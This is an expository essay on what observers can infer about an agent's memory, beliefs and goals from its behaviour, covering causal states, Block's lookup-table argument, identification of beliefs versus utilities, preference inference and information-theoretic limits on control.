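Suppose a machine ignores its observations and has two settings. In the first, it outputs 1 and tosses a coin to decide whether to move to the second. In the second, it tosses a coin and either outputs 1 and stays there or outputs 0 and returns to the first. Just after a 0, the machine is in the first setting, so the next output can't be 0. After one 1, the chance that the next output is 0 is 1/4. After two it is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and it rises towards 1/2 with every further 1. Each number of 1s since the last 0 therefore corresponds to a separate causal state,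 and the ε-transducer has infinitely many, although two settings and a coin produce the same policy. An outsider who knows only the policy can't tell whether the two-setting machine or the ε-transducer is inside.

An agent can also need less memory if that memory is quantum rather than classical. Elliott and colleagues prove that the quantum agent that uses the least memory still has one memory state for each causal state, but these states can partly overlap, which reduces the memory needed. The policy fixes the same classes of histories in both cases, but not how much memory the agent needs to store them.

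If a machine's history determines its state, then all the histories that lead to one state must have the same future, and so belong to one causal state. We can therefore sort the machine's states into the causal states of its policy, even if it has more states than necessary, as we sorted the positions of the dial into odd and even. The policy guarantees that this sorting exists, but not that any single part of the machine corresponds to "odd".

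### Block's lookup table

A lookup table is a much larger machine for the same job. To carry out the parity policy for up to 50 observations, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of that length or shorter:

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{50} = 2^{51} - 1 \approx 2.25 \times 10^{15}$$

At one bit for each of these 2.25 quadrillion entries, the table would need about 280 terabytes, while the switch stores one bit. Their policies are identical through the 50th observation, but the table has no entries beyond that point, and the switch still works.

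The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the behaviourist view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly in conversation, whatever the other person says. This view developed from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour, provided that one party's side is sensible throughout. To keep that side consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each further reply from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. Block says the machine "has the intelligence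 of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible reply.

Block judges the machine unintelligent because it does something so simple with its tapes. He agrees that the programmers did all the thinking, but says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tapes had come about by cosmic accident. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligence, and he accepts that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their mental processes were very different from ours.

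Legg and Hutter, who were prepared to call a gigantic table intelligent, would reject the verdict. But whatever counts as intelligence, a table and a machine that calculates can share a policy. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. That argument depends on finding something wrong with the behaviour, so it can't distinguish the parity table from the switch, which respond identically to the first 50 observations.

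### Could such a table exist?

Block considers the objection that the conversation machine is impossibly large. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a lookup table could cover. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store as big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across), could hold a table covering less than 37 seconds of conversation. Making the store ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

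A store that size would also be useless, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If light has to reach the answer before the conversation ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, Shieber calculates a limit of less than six seconds.

Block's main answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence means the capacity to reply sensibly, then one imaginable machine with that capacity and no intelligence refutes the definition, whatever physics allows. This is a good answer to a claim about the meaning of a word, but it is less helpful for judging an actual machine. If a machine has talked sensibly for an hour, we can use Shieber's calculation to conclude that it isn't working from a complete table.

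A behaviourist might therefore require intelligent behaviour to come from a process that avoids this kind of explosive growth. Dennett told Block that he accepted a definition of this sort. Block replies that this requirement is about what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has given up the idea that behaviour is enough. I think Block is right, and his point also applies to policies. A policy doesn't limit how much memory the machine that produces it can have. That limit has to come from physics or from knowing how someone built the agent.

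Block also argues that the condition is hard to state. If a process only has to postpone the explosion for the length of a conversation, a smaller set of stored conversations combined with simple tricks for changing the subject might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since human brains may also only postpone it. Shieber's figures weaken the first part of this argument if the machine uses a complete table, but not if it mixes tables with tricks.

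The condition also wouldn't exclude every strange machine. Block imagines a computer that simulates every particle in your body and uses the result to control a robot. It would do what you do in every situation, and because it solves the same equations over and over, simulating a year would need no more equipment than simulating an hour. Block thinks the computer arguably isn't intelligent, since it is calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about your reply. Even if it is intelligent, its internal processes are very different from a person's.

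### What a memory limit leaves open

A machine that uses a table has to store the table, which never changes, and its current place in the table, which changes at every step. Storing the current place takes little memory. It takes 51 bits for the parity table and about 5,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, for one of Block's $10^{1500}$ conversations. The number of states in Moore's sense measures only this changing part. A limit on changing memory would therefore allow enormous tables unless it was very tight, so a useful limit has to cover the fixed part as well.

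Even then, it excludes only the longer tables. At Shieber's density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the parity table for 50 observations would fill a little over two litres, and the table for 100 observations would fill about 2,500 cubic kilometres.

If the limit on changing memory leaves a machine just enough states to carry out its policy, the policy determines those states and the moves between them. With even one spare bit, the policy no longer determines them. For example, the parity switch could have a second switch beside it that always shows the latest observation, or one that turns on when the first 0 arrives and stays on. If the output never depends on the second switch, the policy stays the same, and no experiment with inputs and outputs can show what that switch records or whether it exists.

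High and Low, the two agents that always press left, respond the same way after every history, so their policy has only one causal state and needs no changing memory. Moore's procedure reduces both agents to the same one-state machine. A one-state machine can still contain High's prediction of 0.9 or Low's prediction of 0.1, because neither number ever changes and each can be part of the machine's fixed design.

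A tight limit does exclude predictions that depend on something the policy ignores. The two-state parity machine could predict a 1 with probability 0.9 when the count is odd and 0.2 when it is even, or use any other pair of numbers. But its prediction couldn't depend on the latest observation, because the machine has nowhere to record that observation. So a policy and a strict limit on changing memory determine which histories the predictor must treat alike, but not what it predicts after any of them.

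Strict memory limits are rare in practice, since an agent can have more memory than its policy needs. An outsider would need evidence that a real agent's memory is scarce, for example from its design or the resources needed to run it, to infer that it has no unused records.

### Three models of the same interaction

Even when an agent has as few states as its policy allows, those states may not be a model of the world. The policy groups histories by what the agent will do, but a world model has to group them by what the environment will do. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define three separate models, each with the fewest states its purpose requires.

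- The environment model predicts observations, given any future sequence of actions.
- The agent model predicts actions, given any future sequence of observations. It is the ε-transducer of the policy.
- The joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

In their example of a hidden bit that an agent sees through noise, these models have very different sizes. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action the agent gets a reading of the bit, which we can suppose is right four times out of five. The agent is a controller with three modes.

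| Mode | Action | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| α | reset | β |
| β | hold | γ if the reading is 1, α if it is 0 |
| γ | hold | α |

The agent model has three states, one for each mode. The controller resets only in α. It holds in both β and γ, but if the reading is then 1, it holds again after β and resets after γ, so these two states can't be merged.

The environment model has infinitely many states. After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. If the agent keeps holding and keeps getting 1s, this probability rises to 0.941, then 0.985, and so on. The chance that one more hold will give a 1 rises with it, from 0.68 to 0.765 to 0.791, approaching 0.8. Every extra reading of 1 leads to a new prediction, so each of these histories needs its own state.

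The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so most of these histories never occur when it is running. The joint model needs only five states.

| Mode | Readings since the reset | Chance that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant | irrelevant | 0.5 |
| β | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| γ | 1, then 1 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| γ | 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

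In mode α the controller is about to reset the bit, so nothing it has read so far will help predict the next reading.

The controller always goes from α to β, whatever the first reading is, so it keeps no record of that reading. Someone who knew only that the controller was in β would give the next reading a 0.5 chance of being 1, while someone who knew the full history would give it either 0.68 or 0.32. For γ, the chance would be 0.68 without the history and either 0.765 or 0.5 with it. The controller's three modes contain everything it needs to act as it does, but not enough to best predict its next observation, even when it follows its usual routine.

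The smallest machine for acting can also have *more* states than a model of the environment. Suppose the parity machine observes the tosses of a fair coin. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so the environment model has one state. The agent model has two, because the machine has to remember whether the number of 1s is odd.

This is compatible with the result that competence at enough goals reveals the environment's transition probabilities. Those probabilities are the same after every history, so an agent doesn't have to keep them in its changing memory. They can affect its choices through its fixed rules, as the 0.8 did in the engineer's list.

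### Why one model doesn't give the others

In general, we can't derive any one of the three models from another. If the sensor in the example were right nine times out of ten, the environment and joint models would change, but the agent model would not, because the controller would follow the same rules. The environment model doesn't depend on which controller we connect to it. If the hidden bit flipped on every third consecutive hold, the environment model would change but the joint model would not, because the controller never holds three times in a row.

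We also can't simply combine the states of the environment and agent models to get those of the joint model. Baltieri and colleagues show that, under some extra assumptions, the number of joint states is at most the number of environment states times the number of agent states. In the example, the joint model has five states but this bound is infinite, because one of the separate models has three states and the other has infinitely many.

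Baltieri and colleagues find a closer relationship by restricting the environment model to actions that the agent might take. The controller never holds in mode α, for instance. Given a hold there, the restricted model returns a failure symbol and enters a "sink", a state in which it returns the same symbol forever. The restricted model has six states instead of infinitely many, made up of the sink and five ordinary states, one for each row of the last table. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one. Each ordinary state of the restricted model corresponds to one or more joint states, so there can never be more ordinary states than joint states.

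But the restricted model reflects the controller as well as the environment. Suppose the two readings after a reset are 1 then 0, or 0 then 1. The evidence cancels out either way, so the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the unrestricted environment model puts both histories in the same state. The restricted model separates them because the controller resets after the first history and holds after the second.

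Someone who trained a predictor on records of this controller could therefore get five states that predict those records as well as possible but offer no guidance about a third hold. For this reason, Baltieri and colleagues recommend that researchers who find a state inside a trained AI system ask whether it is a state of the environment, the agent, or the two together before asking whether it represents a belief about the world.

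## What can be inferred when the goal is unknown or the situation is new

An observer of a real agent rarely knows its whole policy, because they see what it does in only some situations. They often don't know its goal either.

### How beliefs and goals trade off

Suppose an agent will give up at most 3 points for full protection against an accident. It may expect to lose 10 points with probability 0.3, or 5 points with probability 0.6. The expected loss is 3 points in both cases, so we can infer only the product of the probability and the loss.

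An observer can tell the two agents apart by setting the stakes. The first agent will give up to 3 points for a ticket that returns 10 if the accident happens, and the second will give up to 6. But this works only if a point is worth as much to the agent after an accident as without one.

Economists call the difficulty the identification problem. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out in general form. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability an agent gives to state $s$, and let $u_s$ be its utility function in that state. Now take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability, and rescale the utilities to match:

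$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

If we change the probability an agent assigns to each state and rescale its utilities in that state to compensate, every option has the same expected utility as before. Even someone who knew how the agent ranked all possible bets couldn't tell which probabilities it held. Savage's theorem gets a unique probability distribution only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage knew this, and wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was willing to live with it.

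Tsakas adapts an example from those letters. An illness has paralysed a man, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he will recover with probability 0.9. But she may value money more if he is well and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well, her indifference implies a probability of only 0.1.

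Tsakas solves this by asking her about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. So if she bets on whether he got the drug, and the bets count only if he recovers, they reveal her probability that he got it given that he recovers. This holds however much she values money in that case. Bets that count only if he doesn't recover likewise reveal her probability that he got the drug given that he doesn't.

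Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her overall probability for the drug is 0.5, so her probability $r$ that he will recover must satisfy

$$0.8r + 0.4(1-r) = 0.5$$

This gives $r = 0.25$, which includes the drug's possible benefit. She gives "placebo and recovery" a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her probability that he would recover without the drug. So in this example the second reading of the insurance choice is right. The method still requires assumptions about her preferences, but they are easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

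### Why recovery theorems assume a known goal

Sometimes the stakes are obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. If we assume that a server simply wants to win the game, the directions they choose to serve in reveal how they think each direction affects their chance of winning. (The study also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.)

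Richens and colleagues also assume a known goal, since their observer sets each either-or goal and knows what counts as success. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt with the same assumption. In Levine's illustration, an agent chooses between two drugs, and a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter sets the probability that the factor is present, tells the agent that probability, and looks for the probability at which it switches drugs.

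Suppose drug A can work only if the factor is present and drug B only if it is absent. If the agent switches to A when the probability reaches 0.4, then it is indifferent at that point, so

$$0.4 \times (\text{A's success rate}) = 0.6 \times (\text{B's success rate})$$

The agent therefore treats A as 1.5 times as effective in the patients A suits as B is in the patients B suits. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds optimally to a wide enough range of such interventions, an observer can recover the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility, apart from exceptional cases such as exact ties.

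If the agent's goal is unknown, the same switch could also mean that the agent thinks the drugs are equally effective but cares 1.5 times as much about patients with the factor. Levine points out that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour. The as-if account of agents leads to the same conclusion.

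### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest combination of goals and decision process that fits the person's behaviour, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's biases, mistakes and false beliefs. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs where $p(R) = \pi$. Without further restrictions, every reward function is possible, because some planner turns it into $\pi$. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play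 badly, or may be losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner follows $\pi$ whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
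- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

We can't learn anything about what the person wants from these three pairs, but all of them are nearly as simple as possible. Suppose the simplest pair that fits takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding a short instruction to apply its planner to its reward function gives $\pi$, and another short instruction turns $\pi$ into any of the three pairs. If the two instructions take 20 bits together, each of the three pairs takes at most 1,020 bits.

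We can also take the true pair of planner and reward function, reverse every reward, and have the planner reverse them back before it starts. The new pair fits the same policy and takes almost the same number of bits to describe. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than these alternatives. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about what is rational, so someone who knew the policy would still have to make many choices about what counts as a mistake.

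One reply is that the true pair may be the simplest even if it is very complex. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner working on a set of goals, describing the planner and the goals may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The three artificial pairs would then have slightly longer descriptions, because those descriptions have to include the behaviour. Another reply is that a similar argument would apply to physics. We could replace the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe with "laws" that do nothing and a complete list of events, but few people would conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple laws.

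The first reply is a good objection to the conjecture, since evidence that human biases are complicated doesn't show that a shorter description exists. But it doesn't help with the reversed pair. Reversing the rewards twice restores the original, so we could describe either pair as the reverse of the other, and a small difference in length could favour the wrong one. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. All of these pairs predict what a person will do equally well, but that isn't enough if we want to know which part is the goal, perhaps to help the person achieve it.

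Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. A penalty for computing time wouldn't exclude the first artificial pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex wouldn't help, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone could combine two artificial pairs, using one in some states and the other in the rest. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

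Their poker example shows that the same action can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. Alice calls Bob's bet with a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the other two tens. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he does. If she could see Bob's cards, we would know what she believed, and her choice would show which result she wanted.

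### A known goal in a new situation

Even if an agent is rational and has accurate expectations about its usual surroundings, an observer who knows its goal may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far such an observer can narrow the possibilities.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model. In such a model, the value of each variable depends on its direct causes and on hidden random influences. The model also covers interventions, which set a variable from outside and disconnect it from its usual causes. For example, smoke is normally evidence of fire, but not when it comes from a smoke machine. They also assume that the agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its model. They make no claim about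 how, or whether, the agent stores the model.

They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything observable there, after every decision it could make:

$$\hat P_d(v) = P_d(v) \quad \text{for every decision } d \text{ and observable outcome } v$$

Here $P_d$ is the true probability after decision $d$ and $\hat P_d$ is the agent's. This is an assumption about the agent, but it may be reasonable if the agent has learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer also knows $P_d$ for every decision.

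An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Blood pressure has two values, 0 and 1. The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments would work for each type of patient under two causal models.

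| Type | Usual blood pressure | Works usually (both models) | Works at pressure 1 (first model) | Works at pressure 1 (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | injection | injection | injection |
| 2 | 0 | injection | neither | tablet |
| 3 | 0 | tablet | injection | tablet |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | injection | tablet |

Both models make exactly the same predictions about the usual situation, where the tablet works for two types in five and the injection for three. They also make the same predictions about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is always 1. But the usual data don't show how the other three types would respond at that pressure. According to the first model, the injection would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and the tablet for 20%, so a system with this model would choose the injection. According to the second, the tablet would work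 for 80% and the injection for 40%, so a system with that model would choose the tablet. Both systems are grounded, so the observer can't tell from the usual data which model a system has.

### How far the data narrow the possibilities

The data still exclude some models. For a new situation that fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. If success is all or nothing and the agent has no other information about the patient, their condition for ruling out decision $d^*$ is that some alternative $d$ satisfies

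$$P_d(\text{success}, z) - \big[P_{d^*}(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big] > 0$$

The first term is the worst case for $d$, where $d$ works only for the patients who already had $Z = z$ and responded to it. The bracket is the best case for $d^*$, where $d^*$ also works for every patient whose $Z$ was usually different.

In the example, patients who usually have a blood pressure of 1 and respond to the injection make up 0.4 of all patients (types 1 and 4). Those who usually have that pressure and respond to the tablet make up 0.2 (type 4). The remaining 0.6 usually have a blood pressure of 0. The injection's worst-case success rate is therefore 0.4, and the tablet's best-case rate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out the tablet. The tablet's worst-case rate is 0.2 and the injection's best-case rate is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, a difference of −0.8, so the observer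 can't rule out the injection either.

Together, these figures mean that the injection's success rate in the system's internal model could be anywhere from 0.4 lower than the tablet's to 0.8 higher. Without any data, the range would be from 1 lower to 1 higher.

The range would be narrower if the new situation were more like the old one. Suppose 90% of patients usually had a blood pressure of 1, and the injection worked for 70% of all patients and the tablet for 30%. In the new situation, the injection would work for at least 70% and the tablet for at most 30% + 10% = 40%, so any grounded system would choose the injection.

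The observer also has to know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something different now determines blood pressure can't rule out any decision, whatever data they have. Knowing how common each blood pressure is in the new situation helps a little. For a group of older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, the system's estimate of the injection's success rate can't be more than 0.55 below its estimate for the tablet. But the system could still prefer either treatment.

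Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent. The table gives the resulting ranges for patients on the second drug.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of the injection | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded model, known goal | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model's probabilities off by up to 0.1, known goal | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Grounded model, goal that counts at least 90% of true successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
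| Grounded model, unknown goal | −1 | 1 |

The last row again shows the trade-off between beliefs and goals. An observer who knows nothing about the system's goal can't infer anything about which treatment it will prefer, even if the system's model is perfectly accurate in its usual environment. The third row shows that a rough idea of the goal can be useful.

We can't infer all of the system's beliefs, even in its usual environment. The injection fails for 40% of patients, and the tablet works for 40%. Another grounded model could imply that the tablet would have worked for all the patients the injection failed, or for none of them. So if a system gives everyone the injection, the share of patients it believes it is depriving of a treatment that would have worked could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

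### Evidence that narrows the set of models

If an agent keeps the same model when its goal changes, observing its choices under another known goal can distinguish between models that fit its earlier choices, as the 0.75-point ticket did for the two betting agents. Changing the environment can also help. Suppose someone always opens the left door, which leads to the kitchen. They may want to reach the kitchen or may just like opening the left door. If we swap the rooms and they know about it, we can tell which from their next choice. More generally, Rawat and Rust explain that different reward functions that lead to the same policy in one environment can lead to different policies in another. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them.

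*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2016)* distinguishes uncertainty that more experiments can remove from uncertainty that they can't. For example, no experiment can show whether all of an agent's rewards have been doubled, because doubling them never changes which choice is best. But these results assume that the agent is rational. Without that assumption, no number of experiments could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's artificial pairs, because the pairs fit the agent's whole policy.

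Interventions can also narrow down the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent is grounded in several environments, including some where experimenters have fixed certain variables, the observer can predict its choices elsewhere within tighter limits. If the observer knew that the agent was grounded in a trial that fixed everyone's blood pressure at 1, they would know exactly how effective the agent thought each treatment was in that situation. Knowledge of the causes involved can also rule out some models without a new trial, for example if the observer and the agent both know that a measured factor accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery.

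The observer can also make stronger assumptions about rationality, and usually has to. In the thermostat's room, a policy based on the current reading contains only two numbers, the probabilities of "on" when the room is cold and when it is warm. An explanation of that policy may contain nine: four rewards, four transition probabilities and a number for how much less the agent values later rewards. Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer what people want from their choices.

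Assuming that an agent's predictor is accurate is reasonable if the aim is to learn about people's goals, but not if it is to learn about their beliefs, because the observer can't then use the agent's behaviour to test whether the predictor is accurate. Grounding is a weaker assumption, because it requires accuracy only in environments the agent already knows.

An observer who only wants to predict a decision may not need to identify the agent's model. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new situations are the same for every explanation that fits the data. For example, if 90% of patients usually have a blood pressure of 1, the observer can rule out the tablet without knowing what the system expects for the other 10%.

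## The bits needed to act

An observer can sometimes work out how much information about its surroundings an agent uses to act, even if the observer can't tell what the agent believes or wants. A thermostat that heats only cold rooms has to send information about whether the room is cold from its sensor to its switch, while a heater that is always on needs no information about the room.

### Blind and sighted control

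Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, ask how much information a controller needs to make an uncertain system more predictable. The system starts in a state $X$, the controller takes an action $A$, and the system ends in a state $X'$. A blind controller picks its action without any information about $X$, like someone who pulls the hand brake whatever the car is doing. A sighted controller uses a sensor. (Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.)

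Their theorem, which they first published in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, limits how much entropy a controller can remove:

$$H(X) - H(X') \;\leq\; \Delta_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

The left side is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy a blind controller could remove with the same actions, whatever the starting probabilities. $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between the starting state and the action.

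Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either flip it or leave it. A controller that can't see the switch can't remove any entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be up or down after a flip. A controller that can see it can leave it when it is up and flip it when it is down, so the switch always finishes in the up position. This removes 1 bit of entropy and uses 1 bit of information. If the sensor is wrong one time in four, the switch finishes in the wrong position one time in four, which leaves 0.811 bits of entropy. The controller has then removed 0.189 bits, the same amount of information that its action carries about the starting position.

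If the controller had a third action that pushed the switch up from either position, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without sensing the switch's position. $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ would then be 1, and the switch always ending in the up position would be no evidence that the controller had a sensor.

The proof depends on treating a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones.

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes one particular action $a$. The starting states on those occasions have their own probabilities, and the controller treats them all alike, as a blind controller would. It therefore removes at most $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ from them, so $H(X' \mid a) \geq H(X \mid a) - \Delta_{\text{blind}}$.
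2. Averaging over all the actions gives $H(X' \mid A) \geq H(X \mid A) - \Delta_{\text{blind}}$.
3. Learning the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so $H(X')$ is at least $H(X' \mid A)$, and therefore at least $H(X \mid A) - \Delta_{\text{blind}}$.
4. Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, because $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ is the mutual information.

$\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ has to cover every possible set of starting probabilities because of Step 1. The states that lead to one action may be much less varied than the states as a whole, and a blind controller may do much better with them.

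The theorem therefore allows one bit of information to improve on the best blind result *in the same situation* by more than one bit. Suppose a lock has 32 possible codes. The right code opens it, and a wrong one sends it at random into one of 31 other states. If only two codes are possible, equally likely, a controller that learns which is right always opens the lock, and so removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and *adds* about 2.5 bits, so the one bit of information makes a difference of almost 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is the best blind result in any situation. A blind controller that faced only one possible code would add no entropy, so $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is 0, and the controller that learns the code removes exactly the 1 bit that the theorem allows.

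### A guessing game

A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters one of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player should enter any string except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32 and each of 30 other strings with probability 1/32, so its entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with 1s, and so guesses two strings correctly instead of one. Each further digit the player sees doubles the number of strings guessed correctly.

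| Digits seen | Strings guessed correctly | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The first digit reduces the output's entropy by less than 0.1 bits and the last by 2.83 bits, although each gives the player exactly 1 bit of information.

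In this game $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is 1 bit. A blind player can remove that much if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000. An observer who sees a player remove 2.17 bits can therefore conclude that the player's guesses carry at least 1.17 bits about the computer's string, though they actually carry 4. The observer can get a tighter bound by changing the starting probabilities. If every string the computer picks ends in 1, the same player removes all 4 bits of the starting entropy, so the guesses must carry at least 3 bits.

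The theorem gives no evidence that a player who sees three digits has any information, since 0.89 is less than 1. But an observer who knows that all 32 strings are equally likely can tell directly that this player isn't blind, because a blind player could then remove at most 0.06 bits.

A player can also have information and waste it. For example, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each will never match the computer's string. The entries carry 5 bits of information about that string, but the output still has its full 5 bits of entropy, which is worse than the best blind result.

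Touchette and Lloyd give a less contrived example. A controller tries to bring a quantity to its target by subtracting the deviation its sensor shows. Suppose the true deviations and the sensor's errors follow bell curves of the same width. Each reading carries half a bit about the deviation. If the controller subtracts the full reading, it only replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, and removes no entropy. If it subtracts half the reading, it removes exactly half a bit. In both cases the sensor is the same, and the controller's actions carry the same information about the deviation.

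So under the theorem, a large drop in entropy shows that a controller uses information, but a small drop doesn't show that it has none.

### The fewest bits for a given reward

An agent can remove entropy without reaching its goal. A thermostat that reliably leaves a room freezing removes as much entropy as one that reliably leaves it comfortable.

Replacing entropy with reward isn't enough to give a similar theorem about goals. Expected reward is an average over pairs of a state and an action, so it can't exceed the reward for the best pair. A blind controller that always starts in that pair's state and takes its action would get that reward. The blind term would already equal the maximum possible reward, so the information term would add nothing.

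Another approach is to fix how often each state occurs, then look for the policy that earns a given reward with the fewest bits. The resulting minimum is what van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, call the relevant information:

$$\min_{\pi} I(S;A) \quad \text{over all policies } \pi \text{ that reach the required reward}$$

Here $S$ is the state and $A$ the action. The paper's reason for looking for the minimum is that sensing and thinking use a significant part of an animal's energy, in flies as well as people. Much of what an animal could sense doesn't matter for the task. For example, an animal crossing a forest needs to know where the trees are but not what colour they are.

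Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. An agent earns 1 point if it turns the heater on in a cold room or off in a warm one, and 0 otherwise. If it takes the right action with probability $q$ in either state, its action carries $1 - H(q)$ bits about the room, where $H(q)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. No other policy earns the same average reward with fewer bits.

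| Average reward | Bits per decision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 |

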